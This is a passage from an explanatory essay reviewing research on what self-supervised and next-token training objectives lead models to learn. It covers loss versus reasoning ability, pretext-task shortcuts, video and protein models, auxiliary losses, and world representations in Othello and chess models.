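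Minniti and colleagues ran a similar experiment and also found that networks learned more common tasks earlier (the rank correlation between how common a task was and when the network learned it was -0.80). They then made some tasks depend on the answers to simpler ones. When the harder tasks appeared only slightly more often than the simpler ones, networks learned the simpler ones first and seemed to build on them. When the harder tasks appeared five times as often, networks learned most of them first, apparently by a direct shortcut. How often each part of a problem appears in the data can therefore affect what a model learns in order to lower its loss.

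Networks can also fail to learn the harder patterns. *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025) compares ordinary transformers with looped ones, which pass their input through the same layers several times. In its experiments, the ordinary transformers stopped progressing after learning simple patterns, while the looped ones went on to learn complex patterns. So training may fail to produce reasoning even when reasoning would reduce the loss.

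### Does a lower loss mean more ability?

If Gwern is right, scores on reasoning tests should begin to improve only after the loss has fallen a long way. Du, Zeng and colleagues found something close to this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests.

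On eight tests, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, which were exam questions and math word problems in both languages, scores were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats (about 3.2 bits) per token. The threshold was about the same for all model sizes, and it still appeared when the researchers measured the probability given to the correct answer instead of counting correct answers.

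The result supports the order of learning that Gwern described. It doesn't show that solving word problems brought the loss below 2.2, since the loss is an average over every kind of text in the corpus and many things improve at once. The 2.2 figure is also specific to this corpus and tokenizer. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) likewise found that runs with different training strategies and model sizes fell on a single curve relating loss to performance on other tasks.

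Other experiments separate the two. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, used artificial languages for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. The models predicted a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activations to identify parts of the grammar that had generated the sentence. They compared a normally trained transformer with one that they had deliberately trained to do badly on such tests while keeping its loss low. They also included a lookup table that contained the exact probability of every word:

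| Predictor | Loss (lowest possible: 3.196) | Accuracy on first grammar task | Accuracy on second grammar task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained transformer | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Transformer trained to do badly | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table predicts perfectly but is the least useful for both tasks. Larger models also did better than smaller ones with nearly the same loss, and accuracy kept rising with further training after the loss had stopped falling. These languages are much simpler than real text, where no model has come close to the lowest possible loss. The experiments did not show how serious the problem is for large models.

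Later work found differences on real text as well. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. Models with lower loss usually did better on later tasks, but in three of the five groups, some did worse than models with higher loss.

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, found that lowering the training loss improves some abilities more reliably than others. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. When the researchers added experts without increasing the number each token used, the training loss kept falling, and so did errors on tests of trivia and common sense. Performance on mathematical word problems improved at first,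 then got worse. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra computation when answering removed this pattern. Among models with the same loss, those that used more computation per token reasoned better.

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) reports a similar split between memory and reasoning in looped transformers. Loss predicted performance on memory tasks very well, but looped models did better on reasoning tasks than ordinary models with the same loss. A model can lower its average loss by storing more facts, and adding experts or parameters makes that easier. Falling loss is decent evidence of growing ability among models built in the same way, but it is better evidence of memory than of reasoning.

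### People against models

Comparing models with people is another way to check how much ability a good loss requires. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) found that people predict text worse than small models. They ran two experiments with passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

In the first experiment, 60 people read passages one token at a time and guessed the next token, seeing the right answer after each guess. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29 percent right. On the same text, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, got 56 percent. Even GPT-Neo-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, beat every participant.

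The loss measures how a predictor spreads probability over the possible next tokens, which a person's first guess doesn't show. Nobody can assign probabilities to 50,000 tokens by hand, so the second experiment estimated people's probabilities from comparisons. Each of 54 participants saw the beginning of a text and two possible next tokens, one real and one produced by a small model, and rated the probability that a given one was real, from 1 to 99 percent.

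Such answers are enough to calculate a probability. Suppose only three tokens were possible, and a participant considered the real one twice as likely as the second and four times as likely as the third. The three probabilities must add up to 1, so the participant's probability for the real token is 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/4), or about 57 percent. The researchers estimated people's perplexity from a sample of comparisons, with some corrections for how they chose the alternatives, and found it worse than that of GPT-2-small, a model with 117 million parameters.

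The second estimate is rough because it assumes that everyone has the same probabilities in mind, participants could choose from only 11 answers, and some of them found the scoring hard to understand. People who are bad at stating probabilities would also do badly even if they understood the text perfectly.

An objection to both experiments is that most participants had played for only minutes or hours and had never studied how models divide text into tokens. People call a Go program superhuman by comparing it with professionals who have trained for years and were the best of a very large number of players. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap between people and models became considerably smaller, although they could not tell how much of this was due to unfamiliar tokens. Seven people made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, and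 scored only between 26 and 32 percent. This suggests that practice doesn't help quickly, but it is little evidence of what years of practice would do. The researchers thought that practiced people might beat some of the smaller models but were very unlikely to beat much larger ones.

The comparison is informative even if champions could do better. The participants could write coherent text and GPT-2 mostly could not, yet models like it predicted text better than they did. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, using many details that don't affect coherence.

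Reading is a task on which models can be compared with people who have had years of practice. People read a word faster when they find it predictable, so their reading times indirectly measure what they expected. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) reports that in earlier studies, models that predicted text better also matched reading times better. From about 2022, further improvements in prediction made the match worse, because many words were much more predictable to the models than to readers.

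Oh and Linzen attribute this mainly to memory. Given a sentence about the city where Elvis Presley was born, a model is likely to predict "Tupelo", but many readers don't know the answer or have forgotten it. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while Meta's Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion. Models can also retrieve exact words from thousands of words earlier. When a passage appears twice in a text, they predict the second occurrence almost perfectly, unlike people.

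If this explanation is right, a good part of the recent advantage over readers comes from recalling facts and earlier words, so that advantage shouldn't be taken as a measure of reasoning. Oh and Linzen describe the evidence as preliminary because most of it comes from ordinary texts, where nobody controlled for what readers already knew. They propose recording reading times and using a questionnaire to ask each reader whether they knew the fact in question.

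## Pretext tasks and auxiliary losses

In several branches of machine learning, researchers choose training objectives that are harder or broader than the task they care about. For example, a researcher who wants a network to recognize objects may have a few labeled photographs and millions of unlabeled ones. She can train the network on a puzzle whose answer comes from the photograph itself and which seems impossible to solve without recognizing objects. Researchers call this a pretext task because nobody wants the answers to the puzzle. Like next-token prediction, it is a form of self-supervised learning, which means training on targets taken from the data rather than from human labels.

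The designers of these puzzles expected training to produce any ability that the best score requires. They then measured what their networks had learned, so their work is some of the most direct evidence on when that expectation holds.

### Puzzles made from photographs

Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018) used a very simple task in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*. Their program rotates each photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network assigns a probability to each of the four rotations. The loss is calculated as in next-token prediction, so a network that gives all four rotations equal probability has a loss of 2 bits.

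The loss for predicting an image's rotation doesn't directly measure object recognition, but to tell that a photograph of a dog is upside down, it helps to find the dog's head and legs and know which way up dogs usually appear. The correct answer is nearly always clear because people tend to hold cameras upright, although a ball may look the same in all four positions. Quarter turns also leave no shortcut, meaning a way to score well without the ability the task was meant to require. A program can make a quarter turn just by rearranging pixels, whereas resizing an image leaves traces that a network could detect without knowing what the image shows.

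To find out what the network had learned, Gidaris and colleagues froze it and used labeled images to train small classifiers on the output of each block of layers. The images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.

| Block the classifier read (1 is nearest the image) | Accuracy at naming the object |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% |
| 2 | 89.8% |
| 3 | 86.8% |
| 4 | 74.5% |
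| 5 | 50.4% |

The researchers assume that the later blocks do worse because they specialize in telling rotations apart. In another test, they kept the first two blocks of a rotation network and trained only a third block on labels. The resulting network reached 91.2 percent accuracy, against 92.8 percent for a network of the same design trained entirely on labels and 72.5 percent for one whose first two blocks had random parameters. Learning to predict rotations had therefore given the network most of what it needed to recognize objects, but this could not be seen from its output, which consisted of only four probabilities.

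Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, tried a harder task, but their network learned a shortcut. They cut a square patch and one of its eight neighbors from a photograph, then trained the network to predict where the second patch lay relative to the first. If the patches show a cat's eye and a cat's ear, a network that has learned how a cat's features are arranged can answer easily. Random guessing is right 12.5 percent of the time.

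Doersch and colleagues anticipated shortcuts such as matching a line or texture that continues from one patch into the other, so they left a gap of about half a patch between the two and shifted each patch at random by up to seven pixels. But they found that some of the patches the network treated as similar had nothing in common except their position in different photographs.

The cause was the camera lens. Lenses bend different colors by slightly different amounts, and in some cameras this shrinks the green part of the picture toward the center, relative to the red and blue. Edges then have faint green or magenta fringes, which vary with the distance and direction from the center. A network that can detect these fringes can estimate where each patch came from, and so work out the patches' relative position without recognizing what the picture shows.

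As a check, the researchers trained another network to predict the position of a single patch. On the tenth of photographs where it did best, its error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the center. To block the shortcut in the original puzzle, they either removed the green-magenta difference from every pixel or replaced two of the three color channels with noise. Removing the color difference raised the position error to 0.321, still better than guessing the center, so some clues remained. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) later blurred the color information for the same reason.

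With the fringes suppressed, the network chose the right position 38.4 percent of the time, about as often as people do. Pretraining on the puzzle raised an object detector's average precision from 39.8 to 46.3 percent, while pretraining on 1.3 million labeled photographs raised it to 54.2 percent. But for estimating which way surfaces in a scene face, pretraining on the puzzle worked almost as well as pretraining on the labeled photographs. Doersch and colleagues suggest that a network learns little about geometry from learning to name objects, because geometry hardly matters once an object has been identified. A network trained on a broader objective can therefore learn things it would not learn from a narrower task.

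Their results don't fully support the original reasoning, however. If solving the puzzle mainly required recognizing objects, patches from inside objects should have been easier to place. But accuracy on those patches was 39.2 percent, almost the same as for patches from anywhere.

### Predicting video, and whether it teaches physics

Many newer systems predict hidden parts of an image or video. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025) describes one that Meta trained on more than a million hours of internet video. An encoder turns the visible part of a clip into lists of numbers, called a representation. From this, a second network, the predictor, predicts the representation of the hidden part. The target comes from a slowly updated copy of the encoder that sees the whole clip. Because the model predicts representations instead of pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact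 position of every leaf on a tree, and use its capacity for things like the path of a moving object.

The encoder could satisfy this objective by turning every clip into the same numbers, which would make the prediction perfect and the representation useless. Hong (2026) proves in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* that a language model whose internal state never changes has zero error in predicting its next state, while its next-token predictions are no better than using each token's overall frequency. The slowly updated copy helps prevent this collapse. Even without a collapse, a falling loss is not evidence of a better representation, as the surgical video study *OmniRAS* (2026) points out. Researchers therefore have to test such models on other tasks.

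V-JEPA 2 did well on many of those tasks. It scored 44 percent higher than the best earlier model at predicting what a person in a kitchen video would do next. Assran and colleagues then trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video, and robot arms in two laboratories used it to pick up and place objects. None of the training data came from those laboratories.

Predicting a video perfectly would also require knowing how objects fall, roll and collide. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested the original V-JEPA with a method from research on infants. They showed it pairs of matched videos, one of them physically impossible (a ball might roll behind a screen and never come out). The model passed if its prediction error was larger for the impossible video. It was right on 98,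 66 and 62 percent of pairs in three collections, against 50 for guessing. A model trained to predict pixels did little better than untrained networks. V-JEPA did well on tests of whether objects continue to exist when hidden, but showed no significant gain over untrained networks on collisions or on solid objects passing through each other.

These scores turned out to depend heavily on the test. *Time-JEPA* (2026) reports 50.7 percent for the original V-JEPA, under a different protocol, on the collection where Garrido and colleagues found 66. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, replaced the simple scenes of the easiest collection, IntPhys, with realistic ones in which the camera may move and objects stay hidden for longer:

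| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| VideoMAEv2 (predicts pixels) | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| People | not reported | 96.4% |

A model's correct answer may not reflect an understanding of physics. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tested V-JEPA 2 on animations of a ball that fell toward a solid platform or a gap, then either stopped or kept falling. Stopping is possible on the platform but not over the gap. V-JEPA 2's average prediction error was higher for stopping in both cases, which is the right result for the gap and the wrong one for the platform. A single bias against stopping explains both results. V-JEPA 2's representations do contain some relevant information, since a simple classifier reading them could tell possible from impossible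 events about 58 percent of the time.

*Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) compared a model's prediction error over the whole video with its error only at the place and time where the impossible event became visible. The model had learned from cameras worn by young children. Early in its training, the two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of these, the whole-video error gave the right answer and the error at the event gave the wrong one. By the end of training, the measures agreed on about 89 percent of pairs.

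Video generation models do no better than random guessing when the outcome depends on a small detail. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of nearly identical starting images with opposite outcomes. In one pair, a box rests a few millimeters before or past the point where it would fall off a table. A model passes only if it shows the right outcome for both images, so random guessing passes a quarter of the pairs and a model that always shows the same outcome passes none. The best of 11 models passed 18.3 percent. When the prompt stated the correct outcome, the best model passed 73.7 percent, so it could usually generate the right outcome but could not predict it.

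The images contained the relevant information. Luo and colleagues gave the same images to a vision-language model, which reads images and answers in text. Its answer changed 61 percent of the time when they moved an object across the tipping point, compared with 15 percent when they moved it the same distance without crossing that point. The video models changed their outcomes about equally often in both cases.

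Predicting what happens next as well as possible would require measuring how far the box hangs over the edge. But in ordinary video, very few pixels depend on such a measurement, while texture, lighting and smooth motion affect every frame. Learning to make the measurement would therefore barely reduce the average loss, just as rare abilities barely reduce the average next-token loss. This may explain why the generated videos look convincing but get the physics wrong.

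### Predicting missing parts of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, drawn from 20 kinds, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. ESM-2, a family of models with up to 15 billion parameters, learned by predicting hidden amino acids in protein sequences, and its training data included no shapes. *Endowing protein language models with structural knowledge* puts the number of distinct training sequences at roughly 65 million.

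A protein's shape helps a model predict hidden amino acids because amino acids that are far apart in the chain may touch once the protein has folded. If a mutation replaces one with a larger one, the protein may only keep working if its partner is replaced with a smaller one, so the two tend to vary together across related proteins. A model can therefore predict a hidden amino acid better if it has learned which others touch it. ESM models learn to encode these contacts. Their attention maps, which record how strongly the model relates each position to every other, resemble a map of which amino acids touch, and *A survey of downstream applications of evolutionary scale modeling protein language models* notes that researchers can use them directly to predict contacts.

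However, a model can predict contacts from correlations alone, without modeling the forces that fold a protein. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) found that this describes ESM-2 fairly well. They began with the model's consistent error of predicting structured fragments for protein isoforms (alternative versions of a protein from the same gene). They also found that ESM-2 doesn't need the full sequence to predict a contact. *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* similarly distinguishes estimating which amino acids are likely at a position from inferring how a set of proteins evolved from one another.

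Researchers can make the objective depend more on structure by changing what they hide. Walton, Goel and Aghazadeh (2026), in *Structure-Aware Masking for Protein Representation Learning*, hid groups of amino acids that lie close together in the folded protein instead of choosing positions at random. With this change, predictions of how mutations affect a protein's fitness improved by up to 14 percent.

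### Adding extra losses to the main one

Developers who already have an objective for the intended task can keep it and add others. The extra objectives are called auxiliary losses:

*total loss = main loss + λ₁ × first extra loss + λ₂ × second extra loss + …*

The developers choose the weights, λ₁ and λ₂. With a weight of 0.1, for example, reducing that extra loss by 1 offsets a rise of up to 0.1 in the main loss. The model learns nothing from the extra task if the weight is too small, and gets better at the extra task but worse at the main one if it is too large.

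In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) used this design for UNREAL, an agent that learned to play video games and explore three-dimensional mazes. An agent in a maze may wander for a long time before it finds a reward, and until then it learns very little from the main objective. UNREAL therefore also learned to change the pixels in each region of the screen as much as possible, and to predict from recent frames whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. These extra objectives were not part of the intended task, but they trained the same underlying network as the main objective.

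On the mazes, UNREAL averaged 87 percent of an expert human's score, compared with 54 percent for the same agent without the extra tasks, and it learned about ten times as fast. On Atari games it averaged 880 percent of the expert score.

Jaderberg and colleagues also trained the agent to reconstruct the image on its screen as an extra task. It learned faster at first but ended up with lower scores than an agent with no extra task. They think reconstruction directed too much of the network's capacity to irrelevant parts of the image, since objects that brought rewards were rarely in view.

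An extra loss can also protect an ability that the main objective erodes. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter image model without labels. Earlier models of this kind with more than 300 million parameters got worse at representing individual parts of an image during long training runs, because this conflicted with learning to summarize the whole image. The researchers added a training phase with a loss designed to preserve this local information. With its parameters frozen, the resulting model matched or beat specialized systems on a wide range of tasks. According to *Human-JEPA* (2026), V-JEPA 2.1 uses a weighted extra loss for a similar purpose, which makes the model predict representations of the visible parts of a video as well as the hidden ones.

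### A shortcut that next-token training rewards

Next-token prediction can reward a shortcut. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) demonstrates this with a simple path-finding puzzle. For example, a star might have five arms of four nodes each, joined at a central node, with a random number on every node. The model reads a shuffled list of the 20 connections, then the numbers of the center and the tip of one arm. It must write out the path from the center to that tip.

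The only hard part is choosing the right arm, since all five look the same from the center. A solver can find the right arm by working backward from the tip. After that, each step is trivial because every node on an arm leads to only one new node.

During ordinary training, however, the model is always given the correct path up to the token being predicted. It can therefore predict the second, third and fourth nodes on the arm by finding the previous node in the list of connections and copying the node it leads to. A model that has learned only this trick has a loss of log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, on the first node and zero on the other three, an average of 0.58 bits. When it has to find a path on its own, it picks an arm at random and follows it correctly, so it is right one time in five.

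Reaching the lowest possible loss requires solving the puzzle, and choosing the correct arm would reduce the loss by 2.3 bits on every example. But once the model has learned to copy, three of the four nodes provide no training signal for choosing an arm. Partial progress doesn't reduce the loss on the remaining node either, because tracing the path only halfway back from the tip is no better than guessing. Codebreaking in Christiano's version of rock paper scissors likewise gives no credit for partial progress.

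Bachmann and Nagarajan showed that the same kind of network could learn the task with a different objective. When the model had to write the path backward from the tip, every step became a simple lookup, and it learned the task. They also tried hiding the correct path during training, so that the model had to predict all the nodes from the question alone. This removed the copying trick and worked on some of the graphs.

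In multi-token prediction, the model predicts several of the tokens that follow each position, and training adds up the losses. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, trained models to predict four tokens at once. Their 13-billion-parameter models solved 12 percent more problems on one programming test and 17 percent more on another than ordinary models of the same size. Small models did worse with the extra predictions.

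Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) added a different extra task in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. A transformer can look back at any earlier token, so it doesn't need to summarize what it has read. The researchers trained a small second network to predict the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next token, and they trained the transformer to make its states predictable in this way. If the internal state is enough to predict the next token, and the state plus that token is enough to predict the next state, then one can repeat these two steps to the end of the text. The state must therefore contain everything in the past that helps to predict the rest, so it functions as a belief state.

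On path-finding puzzles of three sizes, the new objective brought accuracy close to 100 percent. Predicting several tokens did not solve all three. Teoh and colleagues also tested a number game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player who has 90, 8, 20 and 50 can reach 24 by calculating 90 × 8 = 720, then 50 − 20 = 30, then 720 ÷ 30 = 24. Ordinary training solved 33 percent of the problems, predicting eight tokens ahead solved 57 percent, and predicting eight internal states ahead solved 59 percent. When a model failed, the false equation was usually the last one. It seems to have started without a plan and then written whatever would appear to give the target. On ordinary text the benefits almost disappeared:

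| Objective (1.3-billion-parameter models) | Perplexity on web text | Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests |
|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 10.52 | 58.8% |
| Multi-token, two steps ahead | 11.00 | 58.7% |
| Next internal state, two steps ahead | 10.88 | 59.2% |

Both extra tasks made next-token prediction worse, by 0.05 to 0.06 bits per token. A difference of less than half a percentage point in accuracy is too small to show much. The extra predictions did speed up text generation, by up to 3.3 times for the model that predicted internal states, because it could draft several tokens and then check them together.

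Predicting the next internal state well also doesn't guarantee good predictions further ahead. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (Wang, Cai and Hong, 2026) gives the example of a number that is squared at each step, with random noise of mean 0 and variance 1 added to the result. If the number starts at 0, the best forecast for the next value is 0, and applying the same forecasting rule again gives 0 for the value after that. But the true average two steps ahead is 1, because the noise from the first step is squared, and its square averages 1. A model could minimize its one-step error and still make this mistake.

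### What a reward can demand

A reward for a single task may require very little understanding. For example, a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without predicting anything. But *General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent which can achieve enough different goals needs a predictive model of its surroundings.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all of them visible to the agent. Each action has fixed probabilities of leading to each next state, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The goals are sequences of steps up to some length. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance.

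The proof shows how an outsider could extract the model by watching what the agent chooses. Suppose pulling a lever sometimes opens a door, and the outsider wants to know how likely the agent takes this to be. She gives it a goal that it can achieve in two ways:

- It can press a blue button, then pull the lever 100 times and see the door open at most 20 times.
- It can press a red button, then pull the lever 100 times and see the door open more than 20 times.

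A competent agent presses the button that gives it the better chance. The outsider then repeats the question with thresholds other than 20. If the agent switches from red to blue at around 30, it is acting as though the door opens 30 percent of the time. Repeating this for every state and action gives her a complete table of what leads to what, which is a predictive model of the environment. An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the two options are almost equally good, which makes the estimate less accurate, but the error shrinks as the goals get longer.

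The theorem is about what competence requires, so it does not show that any training method will produce such an agent. No existing agent is likely to meet the condition for every possible goal, including goals as strange as this one. The model is also implicit in the agent's choices, and the agent need not store it in a separate component or be able to use it for anything else. Richens and colleagues prove that agents pursuing only immediate goals need no such model, so the result gives no reason to expect a narrow reward to produce one.

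Experiments can show whether training on a narrow reward improves other abilities. In *Play to Generalize* (2025), Xie, Ma and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters on simple games such as Snake. The model got better at mathematics problems with pictures, although the games contained no equations or diagrams. In *SPIRAL* (2025), Liu, Guertler and colleagues had a language model play a three-card version of poker against itself. Its results improved by 8.6 percent on mathematics tests and 8.4 percent on general reasoning tests.

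Both game experiments used Qwen models, and some of their gains may have come from abilities the models had before they played any games. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model on mathematics problems and gave it rewards at random. Its score on a mathematics test rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the model could already do. Random rewards often failed to help models from other families.

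## What next-token predictors have been found to learn

Researchers can study what a model has learned by training it to predict sequences from a small world that they know completely, such as a board game or a street map. They then look inside the model for a representation of that world, because test scores alone don't show what the model has learned.

### A board inside a list of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same color, and the trapped discs change color. The training games consisted of random legal moves. The model received each game as a list of squares, such as E3 or F4, with no rules, no picture of the board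 and no indication that E3 is next to E4.

On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained network. Memorizing games can't explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

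Researchers tested whether Othello-GPT kept track of the board by training probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some fact from a model's internal activity. After each move, every layer of Othello-GPT represents the game so far as 512 numbers. The probe uses these numbers to predict whether a given square is empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong on 1.7 percent of squares. The same kind of probe was wrong on about 26 percent when using the activity of an untrained network, which still carries some traces of the moves.

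Even if a probe is accurate, the model may contain the information without using it, or the probe may have computed the board state itself, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The second possibility was a serious concern here because the successful probe was a small neural network. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums and so can compute very little on its own, was wrong on more than 20 percent of squares.

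An intervention addresses both doubts by changing the model's internal activity while leaving its input alone. Li and colleagues adjusted the 512 numbers until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed color, then let the model finish its prediction. The model's predictions matched the edited board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the edit had had no effect. Because the list of moves was the same, a model that didn't use its internal board would have kept predicting moves that were legal on the original board. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, which the model cannot have memorized.

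Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then found that linear probes do work if they classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. The rules are the same for both players, so a model only needs to know which discs belong to the player about to move. To turn "mine" into "black", a probe would also need to know whose turn it is, and a weighted sum cannot combine the two facts correctly. With the new labels, a linear probe in *From States to Dynamics* (2026) correctly classified about 99.4 percent of squares in 1,000 new games. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), other researchers have found this kind of board representation even in a single-layer transformer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds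 of language model on the game and concluded that all of them learned the board layout.

These experiments show that next-token training can produce an internal model of something that never appears in the data. But Othello is a favorable case, because almost every disc can affect which moves are legal at some point, and the models trained on millions of Othello games and nothing else.

### A chess model that estimates its players' skill

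Human games also carry information about the players' skill, because a beginner and a master often choose different moves in the same position. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) describes a transformer with 50 million parameters, trained on 16 million games from the website Lichess to predict the written record of each game one character at a time. The model made legal moves 99.8 percent of the time and won 64 percent of its games against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish. Karvonen checked 100 of its games, and by the tenth turn none matched any game in the training data.

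Linear probes identified the contents of 99.6 percent of chess squares, against about 75 percent for an untrained network. Karvonen then chose a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's pattern for that piece from the model's activity. He sampled new moves and checked whether they were legal on a board without the piece. The edit raised the share of legal moves from 41 to 92 percent. Most of the illegal moves made without the edit were attempts to move the missing piece. The edit was imprecise, and in one example it also made other pawns less distinct.

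The training text contained no player ratings, but probes could estimate them. A probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent for a probe on an untrained network. Excluding the players in between made this task easier. When Karvonen used a probe to estimate the rating itself, the average error was 150 points, compared with 215 on an untrained network.

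Interventions showed that the skill estimate affects how the model plays. Karvonen compared the model's average activity in games between strong and weak players, and used the difference to adjust its activity during play:

| Starting position | Games won normally | With skill added | With skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

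He suggests that 20 random moves look like weak play, and that the model therefore predicts more of it. The model was trained only to predict the next character, but it learned something about the players because that made their moves easier to predict.

### Odds on a hidden state

The moves of a chess game determine exactly where the pieces are, but when a source has hidden states, like the earlier two-state machine, even the best predictor can only assign a probability to each state. These probabilities make up its belief state. Shai and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks learn them in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*.

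Researchers trained transformers on the output of small sources whose rules they knew, so they could calculate the correct belief state after any sequence. For a source with three hidden states, a belief state is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The belief states for all possible sequences formed a fractal. The researchers then looked for a flat projection of the transformer's activity that would reproduce the fractal, and found a close match. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that the same kind of geometry has been found in recurrent networks.

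Fitting a projection is a form of probing, so it doesn't by itself show that the network uses the belief state. The match is also less surprising if each belief state gives different odds for the next symbol, since the network must calculate those odds anyway. A more demanding test would use two belief states that give the same odds for the next symbol but different odds for later ones. *Constrained belief updates* says that the theory also covers this case, and that the network represents probabilities for the entire future. Next-token training may not force a transformer to represent all of these probabilities, since it can always look back at earlier tokens.

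Real text presumably has far too many hidden states for any network to list. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) proposes that networks represent each part of a source separately. If a source has five independent parts with three states each, a network needs 243 probabilities to cover every combination but only 15 to cover each part separately. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) extends the work to large language models that encounter a source in their prompt. All of this research required someone to know the source to calculate the right answer, which nobody can do for the internet.

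### Facts that no document states

The information a model needs may also be spread over many documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this case with fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. In one experiment, the examples gave only distances between an unnamed city and cities with familiar names.

No single example identifies the city. If it is 340 kilometers from London, it could be anywhere on a circle around London. If it is also 1,050 kilometers from Madrid, only two places fit, and a distance of 880 kilometers from Berlin rules out every place but Paris. Identifying the city as Paris helps a model predict the other distances, since it has already learned roughly how far Paris is from Rome. After fine-tuning, the model could say that the city was Paris and answer other questions about it, without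 seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning.

Treutlein and colleagues also fine-tuned models on single coin flips, and the models could then identify whether the coin was biased. They fine-tuned other models only on pairs of a number and the result of applying an unknown function to it. These models could then define the function and calculate its inverse.

The researchers wanted to know whether developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing the documents that state it. Their results suggest that a model could reconstruct some of it from hints in other documents. However, every example in the fine-tuning data was a clue to the same hidden fact, and the model had already learned a lot about Paris. In ordinary training, the clues to a particular secret might be a few sentences among trillions of tokens. The experiments show that models can make such inferences,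 but not how often they do so in ordinary training.

Later experiments found that models can describe habits they learned from examples. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), some models that learned to choose the risky option described themselves as risky when asked. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) mentions a model that learned to give 19th-century names for birds and then generally behaved as if it were living in the 19th century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes models that absorbed more from sources that other training examples had supported than from sources that those examples had contradicted.

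### Good directions from a bad map

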